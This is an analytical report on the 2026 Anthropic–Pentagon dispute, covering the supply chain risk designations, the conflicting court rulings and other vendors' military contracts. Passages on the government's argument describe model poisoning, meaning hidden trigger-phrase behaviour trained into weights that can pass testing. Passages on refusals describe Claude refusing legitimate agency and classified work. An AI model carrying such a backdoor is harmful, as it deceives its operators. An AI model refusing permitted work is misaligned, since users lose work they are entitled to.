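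Some Anthropic engineers had security clearances. When Michael raised this in a declaration for the Washington case, Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them access to a deployed model, and that they would be doing the Pentagon's work under its oversight. An engineer with that access might notice something troubling, but the network's secrecy rules would prevent the engineer from telling colleagues without clearances, who would include most of the people at Anthropic who write and enforce its policies.

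Declining to supply its next model would have done nothing about the copy already in use.

### How the government changed its argument

The government's technical case began with Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also said the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

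The memorandum did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. The point about drift seems to rest on a misunderstanding, because nobody was feeding new data to the installed model. A model can become less useful as the world changes, but its supplier does not cause that remotely.

The point about backdoors is harder to dismiss, because the word covers two dangers. A backdoor can be a hidden way into a running system from outside, which an air gap is designed to prevent. It can also be a hidden behavior that a developer trains into the model, such as giving wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. An air gap doesn't prevent this second kind, because the behavior is stored in the weights and needs no connection to the developer.

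In a sworn declaration of 17 March, Michael emphasised outside interference, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. By 20 March, Ramasamy had answered that they had no way to do so. In a second declaration on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and discussed only the danger of new versions.

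Government lawyers later told the California court that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". Instead, they argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, which they called model poisoning. They conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. They also relied on Ramasamy's description of how the Pentagon tests its models, although they had accused Ramasamy's company of planning sabotage.

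The government retreated less in Washington. In the declaration that mentioned cleared engineers, which Anthropic described as newly submitted in April, Michael still listed ways the company could "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery. The appeals judges had asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once the Pentagon has it. At the hearing they pressed the lawyers on its "black box" nature, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. In September the majority accepted the fear that Anthropic might build refusals into a future version, which would not require access to a running model.

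The argument about new versions is much stronger than the one about switching Claude off. Testers can try thousands of prompts, but a model that misbehaves only after one rare phrase could pass every test. Nobody can rule out such behavior by inspecting the weights. If a developer wanted to harm a government customer and was willing to take the risk, training would be the obvious time to do it.

But this problem applies to every company that sells a closed model to the military, and the Pentagon was signing contracts with several of them. The Pentagon had searched Anthropic's technology for intrusions, but its lawyers cited no findings from that search. It could also decide whether to install new versions, so it could keep the tested one for as long as it liked. Anthropic added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. That seems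 right, because a public quarrel invited suspicion of everything the company delivered.

Anthropic's reply is a weaker answer to the possibility of open refusals. The company might announce that its next model would not help select targets, and the Pentagon would have to accept the limit or go without the model. That would be inconvenient, especially if the new model were far better than the old one. But no one would be deceiving the Pentagon, and soldiers in the middle of an operation would still have the version they had tested.

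### Refusals trained into the model

Trained refusals were the only control that still worked after delivery, and Anthropic had loosened them for this customer. Anthropic explained that commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material because of its ordinary guardrails. That caution makes sense for a public model, since a user who pastes in a document marked secret may have stolen it, but summarising such a document is routine for an intelligence analyst. Anthropic therefore trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial version does.

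The 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from a similar mismatch. The agency was using a commercial model that Anthropic had not adapted for its work. According to an email between Amodei and Michael, the problem was almost resolved.

Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in their briefs as a reason not to trust Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not persuaded. It found no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The refusals also involved a different version of Claude from Claude Gov, which the Pentagon used on its classified networks, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refused requests.

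Even so, the incident suggests why a military would worry. Anthropic could help the health agency because it found out about the problem. On an air-gapped network, it would not see a mistaken refusal unless someone reported it, and if fixing it required a new model, the Pentagon would have to test that model before installing it. An officer whose request fails during an operation is unlikely to care whether the developer meant well. The appeals judges made a similar point in holding that the legal definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat reported.

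Ramasamy said Anthropic had heard only positive feedback about Claude's performance from its government customers, apart from the argument over usage restrictions. This is the seller's account, but it is consistent with the fact that the Pentagon kept expanding its use of the model. If Claude Gov had often refused legitimate military work, Pentagon officials would presumably have complained before the contract talks went wrong.

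It is less clear whether Claude Gov would have refused the two uses that Anthropic prohibited. The appeals court relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, while the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy by technical means. These can both be true because training gives a model general tendencies, such as reluctance to help someone stalk a named person, but the model often can't tell whether a request falls into a policy category such as "mass surveillance of Americans". When a user asks it to match a list of phone numbers with a list of addresses, the request may not reveal whose numbers they are or how many other lists the user has.

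A model that ranks possible targets for an officer to review could receive the same prompts as a model whose ranking goes straight to a drone. Only someone who can see the rest of the system would know whether a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare depended on that fact, which neither the company nor, in many cases, Claude could check.

### Use after the ban

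Many civilian agencies acted on President Trump's order of 27 February within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, a platform it offers to other agencies. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools, and the Treasury had removed the models from its systems by the end of the following week. None of the three needed Anthropic's help to cut off access.

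The Pentagon continued to use Claude, including in the war with Iran. In early March its chief information officer turned the six-month phase-out into an order to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Part of the difficulty was finding every use of Claude, because it was built into other companies' products and some contractors had used it to make things that no longer contained it.

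The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September. The California court's ruling of 27 August still referred to a version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use", and on 26 September ETV Bharat reported that the appeals decision allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude. The removal therefore seems to have taken longer than planned, even though the courts never ordered the Pentagon to keep the model and the California injunction of March expressly left it free to change suppliers. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

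Pentagon leaders may have kept Claude in wartime use for months because the people running the systems knew what Ramasamy later told the court, that Anthropic could not reach the copy they were using. A less likely explanation is that the leaders thought an abrupt removal was more dangerous than anything Anthropic might do.

Claude was helping the military fight a war, but Anthropic did not know how it was being used. Amodei has said he did not know whether the military used Claude in the strike on Minab, in southern Iran. This is consistent with evidence in court that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Using Claude in the strike would not by itself have broken Anthropic's terms. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and a strike is not autonomous if people plan it with a model's help and then decide to carry it out. To judge whether the military had broken the terms, Anthropic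 would have needed to know what Claude was asked, how it answered and who made the decision, and only the government could have told it.

Anthropic also cannot confirm that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. It cannot inspect the classified networks for remaining copies, and a deleted copy looks the same from outside as an unused one. The company has to rely on the Pentagon's account of whether use has ended, as it did for everything that happened while Claude was in service there.

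## Two court rulings on punishing a vendor that refuses

Anthropic sued the government twice on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. One case went to Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California. The other went straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, because Congress lets only that court review exclusions under the second law. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled against it on 25 September.

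Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about what else it could do to a supplier that had refused its terms.

### Dropping a vendor, barring it and isolating it

A government that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. A vendor that loses a customer this way can still compete for the next contract.

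Barring the vendor from defence work is more serious than no longer signing contracts with it. A barred vendor can't compete for the next contract, however good its product, and other contractors can't use its product in their work for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had only stopped signing contracts with Anthropic, Claude would have stayed in the software of companies such as Palantir until the Pentagon made them remove it.

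Hegseth's 27 February ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic went further still. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it pressures a company through its customers and partners.

President Trump's order, issued the same day, is harder to classify. Each agency that stopped using Claude was choosing its own software, but the president made that choice for all of them at once and said the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

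### The two laws

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global electronics industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives agency heads a similar power. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, knew of only one publicly reported use of either power before the Anthropic case, and that was in September 2025. The judges therefore had almost no earlier decisions to guide them.

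| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Effect feared | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product or the information on it |
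| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required by the statute | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

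The definitions look alike, but their differences decided much of the litigation. "Adversary" suggests an enemy, whereas "any person" plainly includes an American company. "Subvert" suggests undermining something from within, while "manipulate" can describe what any engineer does to a product. Both definitions use "maliciously," but grammatically it applies only to adding an unwanted function, which leaves room to argue over whether a supplier can "otherwise manipulate" its product openly and in good faith.

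### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin began with the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim has to show that the First Amendment protects its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

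Anthropic's speech was mainly its public argument with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Government lawyers argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation counts as protected speech. Lin rejected that argument, citing a Supreme Court case in which the justices treated public-sector unions' pay bargaining as a subject of great public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

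The judge looked mainly at what the officials had written to determine their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk was growing because Anthropic had become hostile in the press.

The government answered that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin found that its lawyers had undercut this answer by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Signing the contract would not have removed that fear, so the refusal to sign could not explain a designation based on it. She also pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth first raised the idea after the dispute had reached the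 newspapers.

This is probably the easiest part of her ruling for the government to attack. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the all-lawful-uses clause. A company that accepted the clause would presumably have escaped the designation, even if it had loudly criticised the Pentagon beforehand. But the government had to prove what it would have done to a company that refused quietly, and none of its documents from before the press coverage described Anthropic as a danger.

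The government's lawyers may have hurt its case by citing a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic was out of favour for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump. The news site The Information published the memo on 4 March, the day after the designation, so Lin saw no sign that officials had known of it when they made their decision. Citing it as a reason for distrust also made it look as if criticism was what bothered the Pentagon.

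When the government acts as an employer or customer rather than a lawmaker, it has more freedom, and courts balance the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations well. Lin thought this looser test did not apply because the orders went far beyond any contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. She added that Anthropic would win under it anyway, since the measures covered agencies with no role in national security and companies that were not using Claude for military work. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

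The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, had recently rejected a retaliation claim against a different presidential order, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Lin treated that case as different because the hostile language here was in the orders themselves. The government would probably rely on the earlier case in any appeal.

#### Notice before the punishment

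The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain rights. Damage to a reputation doesn't trigger this requirement by itself, but it does when the government also removes a legal benefit. Lin found both harms, because the Pentagon had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary and the company had lost its right to be considered for federal work.

Lin relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The case concerned Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies, making it ineligible for some contracts. The appeals court held that the government should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it, unless there was a particular need for haste. Lin saw no such need in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon decided when to install any new version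 of Claude.

An earlier exchange might also have corrected Michael's mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models, but the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

#### What counts as a supply chain risk

Michael had written that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a public position on contract terms. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin found no basis for thinking that a company that had argued openly for months would turn to sabotage. If stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier an adversary, the term "adversary" would place no limit on the secretary.

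The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but no record showed that anyone had considered them. His six identical notices to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead, on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

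The government's lawyers had one practical argument for a formal designation, which was that ordinary purchasing rules could not keep Claude out when it arrived through a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that rules on debarred companies already restrict subcontracts above $45,000. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, though, and the exemption might cover some uses of Claude. The Pentagon could also have banned Claude in its own contracts, so the argument shows a need for some restriction on contractors but not necessarily for a formal designation.

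#### The ban on other business

The secondary boycott was the easiest part of the case, since the government had conceded that no statute allowed it. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but she declined. He had declared the ban effective immediately and had never withdrawn it, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. In March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an order blocking the ban.

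#### What Lin left alone

Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order, on the ground that it was retaliation. The health, commerce and veterans' departments, NASA and the securities regulator won on one of the claims because they had taken only interim steps. A few bodies that had done nothing to carry out the orders, including the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

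Her decision did not require anyone to buy Claude, and any agency could still end a contract by lawful means. She also had no power over the designation under section 4713.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, appeals judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

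That order did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But the order left the exclusion in force throughout the litigation. The judges' word "contained" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that it could lose billions of dollars, though that estimate also covered the wider measures, which Lin had already suspended.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

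#### Why an open restriction can be a risk

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, writing for a D.C. Circuit majority that included Judge Rao, gave three reasons why the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding. First, Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Second, those restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Third, a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

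Katsas paid close attention to how Anthropic trains its models. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of broad principles, which Amodei has said gives the model a character and values. Anthropic presents this as a safety feature, but a military buyer may see a product that might decline a lawful order for reasons its maker chose.

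Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain work is shaping the product, and that the refusal denies the user that work. On this reading, it does not matter that the developer announced the restriction beforehand or meant well. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malice.

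Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not change the outcome either. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both phrases.

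There was little evidence of actual failures, since the best-known refusals involved the commercial model and not Claude Gov. But the statute is about risk, and a military doesn't have to wait for a weapon to fail before it replaces the supplier. It is harder to explain why replacing the supplier required a national security designation. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had other options, but the majority rejected that argument too and left it to the secretary to balance the risks of a new technology.

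#### Speech and notice

The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Customers often reject suppliers over contract terms, and a supplier's refusal of a term doesn't become protected speech because the supplier publishes an essay about it.

But Katsas and Lin were describing different speech. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished the company for supporting regulation, while Lin asked whether it had punished the company for publicly criticising the Pentagon during the dispute. The insults from Hegseth and Trump bear much more directly on Lin's question.

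On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 allows the exclusion to come before the chance to contest it if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. By early June, Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation stayed in place.

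#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had stretched the statute too far. Congress passed it, she wrote, to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. An American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product was not what it had in mind. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the opposite of her position and probably a typing error.)

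She also said the decision would mean that the next contractor in a dispute with the secretary must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

To illustrate her concern, suppose a company sells the army small drones whose software will not let them fly near civilian airports. The company advertises this limit, and the army knows about it when it buys the drones. If the army later wants the limit removed and the company refuses, the majority's reasoning seems to let the Pentagon treat the company as a supply chain risk. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But those findings protect the company only if judges examine them closely, and the majority showed little inclination to do so.

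The majority is more persuasive on the words "any person", which are too broad for a rule limited to foreign enemies. Henderson's reading fits the rest of the definition better. A supplier hides sabotage and malicious functions from the customer, and it is natural to read "otherwise manipulate" as covering more conduct of that kind, so an honest warning to the customer does not seem to belong on the list.

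### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern designations under different laws. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit decided that it could be a risk under section 4713, which does not use that word. A company can meet one definition without meeting the other. Lin's case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on other business. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713, so its decision did not revive the order or the ban.

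The two courts are harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims. Hegseth made both designations in early March, after the same negotiation and public quarrel. Lin found that the designation she reviewed was retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that the one it reviewed was a response to a refused contract term. Legally, each finding applies to its own case, and neither court has to follow the other. But the findings conflict as explanations of why the Pentagon acted, though officials may well have had both motives.

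The rulings leave contractors with a partial ban. The section 4713 designation is still in force, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises companies on defence programmes to treat it as an active requirement. Officials will probably ask them to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products in covered work, so they need to check for indirect uses too. But Lin's permanent injunction protects their other business. A shipyard that builds for the navy can still use Claude to check invoices for its civilian ferries, as long as it keeps Claude out of covered work.

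That line may be expensive to maintain. An engineering firm may use the same tools for civilian and military projects, and a programmer may not remember which model wrote part of an old program. Some firms will find it simpler to drop Claude, and Anthropic would then lose some of the business that Lin's ruling protects.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before the full court instead of a three-judge panel. Courts rarely grant such requests, usually when a question is especially important or a panel has departed from the court's earlier decisions. Anthropic can argue that the question is important because the majority's reading could affect every technology company that sells to the government. It may also be able to argue that the panel departed from the Hesai decision on due process, though Anthropic received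 a chance to respond after its exclusion, which section 4713 expressly allows in urgent cases.

Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting the petition. In a filing on 18 November, the government urged the court to leave the September ruling in place. The petition does not suspend the designation, so Anthropic remains excluded unless the judges decide to rehear the case and then rule in its favor. If they refuse to rehear it, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

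The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Technology trade associations also took part. In a similar brief to Lin, trade groups said that their members had to rebuild products for the government and feared that officials could treat them as they had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process.

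The number of briefs is better evidence of who was worried than of who was right, and many of the companies involved sell to the government and would like more protection from it. The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. After Lin's decision, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with her that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. Thayer objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

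Anthropic had offered to stop supplying the Pentagon, which Thayer's position allows. The disagreement is over whether a supplier may insist on its own terms and keep supplying the Pentagon, and whether the Pentagon may do more than stop doing business with it.

### What a vendor risks by refusing

A vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms today can expect to lose the contract, and courts are unlikely to help it. It also risks a designation under section 4713, which would bar its products from the department's systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The Pentagon could make that designation without showing that the vendor had bad intentions or had ever interfered with anything.

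The vendor would probably remain excluded while it sued. Anthropic waited more than six months for a decision, but it had some of the best-known lawyers in the country and rapidly growing revenue from other customers. A small company that sold mostly to defence contractors might not survive that long. Other agencies could follow the Pentagon in excluding the vendor, since they can also use section 4713. Lawfare points out that exclusions under the act could cover all federal contracts.

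A vendor has more protection against the broadest punishments. Lin's ruling would count against officials who again tried to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. A vendor can also still sue for retaliation, but its case would be stronger with a record like the one in California, where officials put their anger in writing. Future officials can avoid leaving such a record by citing the refused contract term and not mentioning the company's politics.

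The September ruling also gives vendors a reason to change how they build their models. The majority tied the risk to Anthropic's willingness to enforce its restrictions through training. A vendor that put its limits only in the contract, and trained the military version of its model to refuse as little as possible, would have a better argument that it could not deny the Pentagon anything. It would be safer from a designation, but it would give up trained refusals, the one limit the Pentagon could not ignore.

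## OpenAI and the other companies that reached agreements

OpenAI reached an agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. It accepted the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it also kept technical controls that Anthropic never had on those networks.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's (CDAO, 2025). Those agreements paid for prototypes, while the negotiations of early 2026 were about putting the companies' models on classified networks.

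On 28 February OpenAI published some of its contract language and three "red lines" barring the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. It claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

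### What the contract language forbids

The published text allows all lawful purposes and then adds limits, most of which depend on other rules. For example, OpenAI's system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but the clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists. No statute bans such weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reminded Hegseth in a July letter. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

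A clause that cites existing law gives much less protection than one that bans a use outright. Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of phone location records for a large American city and wants a model to list everyone who regularly attends a particular church. If the contract only requires compliance with surveillance law, the work goes ahead as long as the Pentagon's lawyers decide that buying and analysing the records is legal. If the contract bans using the model on purchased data about Americans, the analysis breaks the contract even if it is legal.

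OpenAI's original surveillance clause only cited existing law. It required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the phrase "private information" would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Fortune (2026) quoted Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, as saying the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" because the executive order lets agencies collect communications abroad even when doing so also picks up Americans' messages.

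Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the criticism. According to Capacity, he said the company had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced the additional wording on purchased data. The amendment is much closer to a ban and would probably cover the list of churchgoers, because that search is meant to identify particular Americans. But it still opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and applies only to intentional surveillance, so it could still allow searches aimed at foreigners.

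OpenAI added that the Pentagon had promised that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a new agreement. That could protect Americans more than any definition of surveillance, since these agencies specialise in collecting and analysing data. But the promise does not appear in the contract language OpenAI released.

OpenAI and its critics also disagree about whether a later change in law or policy would loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI says it would not, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. A critic quoted by Fortune replied that nothing in the released text prevents the Pentagon from changing its policies. The text partly supports OpenAI, because it cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But that citation concerns testing, and the phrase about human control refers to "Department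 policy" without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

Even a contract that fixed every law at its 2026 wording would not settle who interprets those laws. Government lawyers could still adopt a looser reading of a 1978 surveillance statute.

Limits based on Pentagon policy also depend on whether staff follow the policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The office asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Those principles come from a nonbinding 2021 memo, and some of the projects were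 at an early stage, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the directive in OpenAI's contract.

### The controls OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that it does not rely on contract wording alone. It argues that other companies loosened their models' safeguards for national security work and depended mostly on usage policies. Anthropic's experience supports this argument, because the company had a strict policy but no way to find out whether the Pentagon followed it.

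OpenAI supplies its model only through the cloud and does not install it on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that flies and fires using simpler software. The restriction also does little to limit surveillance, because analysts can use a model running in a data centre.

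The safety software could matter more. OpenAI says it has full discretion over this software, including its classifiers, and will use it to verify that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, OpenAI could block a suspicious request without first winning an argument about the law. Like Claude, though, the software would have difficulty determining whose phone numbers are on a list or whether an officer will review a set of targets.

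A block could also start a contract dispute. The Pentagon could complain that OpenAI had stopped a lawful use, and OpenAI could point to the words "well-established safety and oversight protocols" in the same sentence of the contract. The published language does not settle which side would win, or whether the model would keep running if the Pentagon removed OpenAI's software or shut out its engineers.

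In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) provided evidence about the cleared staff, drawn from more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. An engineer there might notice things a classifier would miss, such as an officer approving every target without reading the list. But the engineers' job is to help the military install and use the system, and an employee who works beside a customer every day may be slow to report that customer.

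The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might confirm or contradict OpenAI's account. The government blacked out all of it.

The documents also started a dispute about trained refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected this wording, which the Pentagon had proposed, and that the released document was an earlier draft.

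The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is still unclear which account is right. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but OpenAI turned down the request and kept the contract.

If OpenAI's description of its controls is accurate, it has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. The Pentagon let OpenAI have that power within days of calling Anthropic a security risk. This suggests the Pentagon cared less about a vendor's technical access than about who had the final say under the contract. The D.C. Circuit later treated a vendor's built-in restrictions as a possible risk, and that reasoning could apply to OpenAI as well.

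OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. In July the company published principles for national security work, under which "sustained or systemic misalignment" might lead it to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership". That wording would allow OpenAI to overlook a single breach. In late November OpenAI was still publicly committed to its three restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

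### Google, xAI and the rest

By 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems. The public knows almost nothing about the terms.

Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises some of the terms, which the news site The Information learned from an unnamed source. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", but the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thought this phrasing had no legal force because it expresses a wish, which the Pentagon could ignore without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal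 policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike.

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson said the company still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the reported terms are right, Google's agreement has weaker wording than the one OpenAI describes and gives Google less control over its safeguards.

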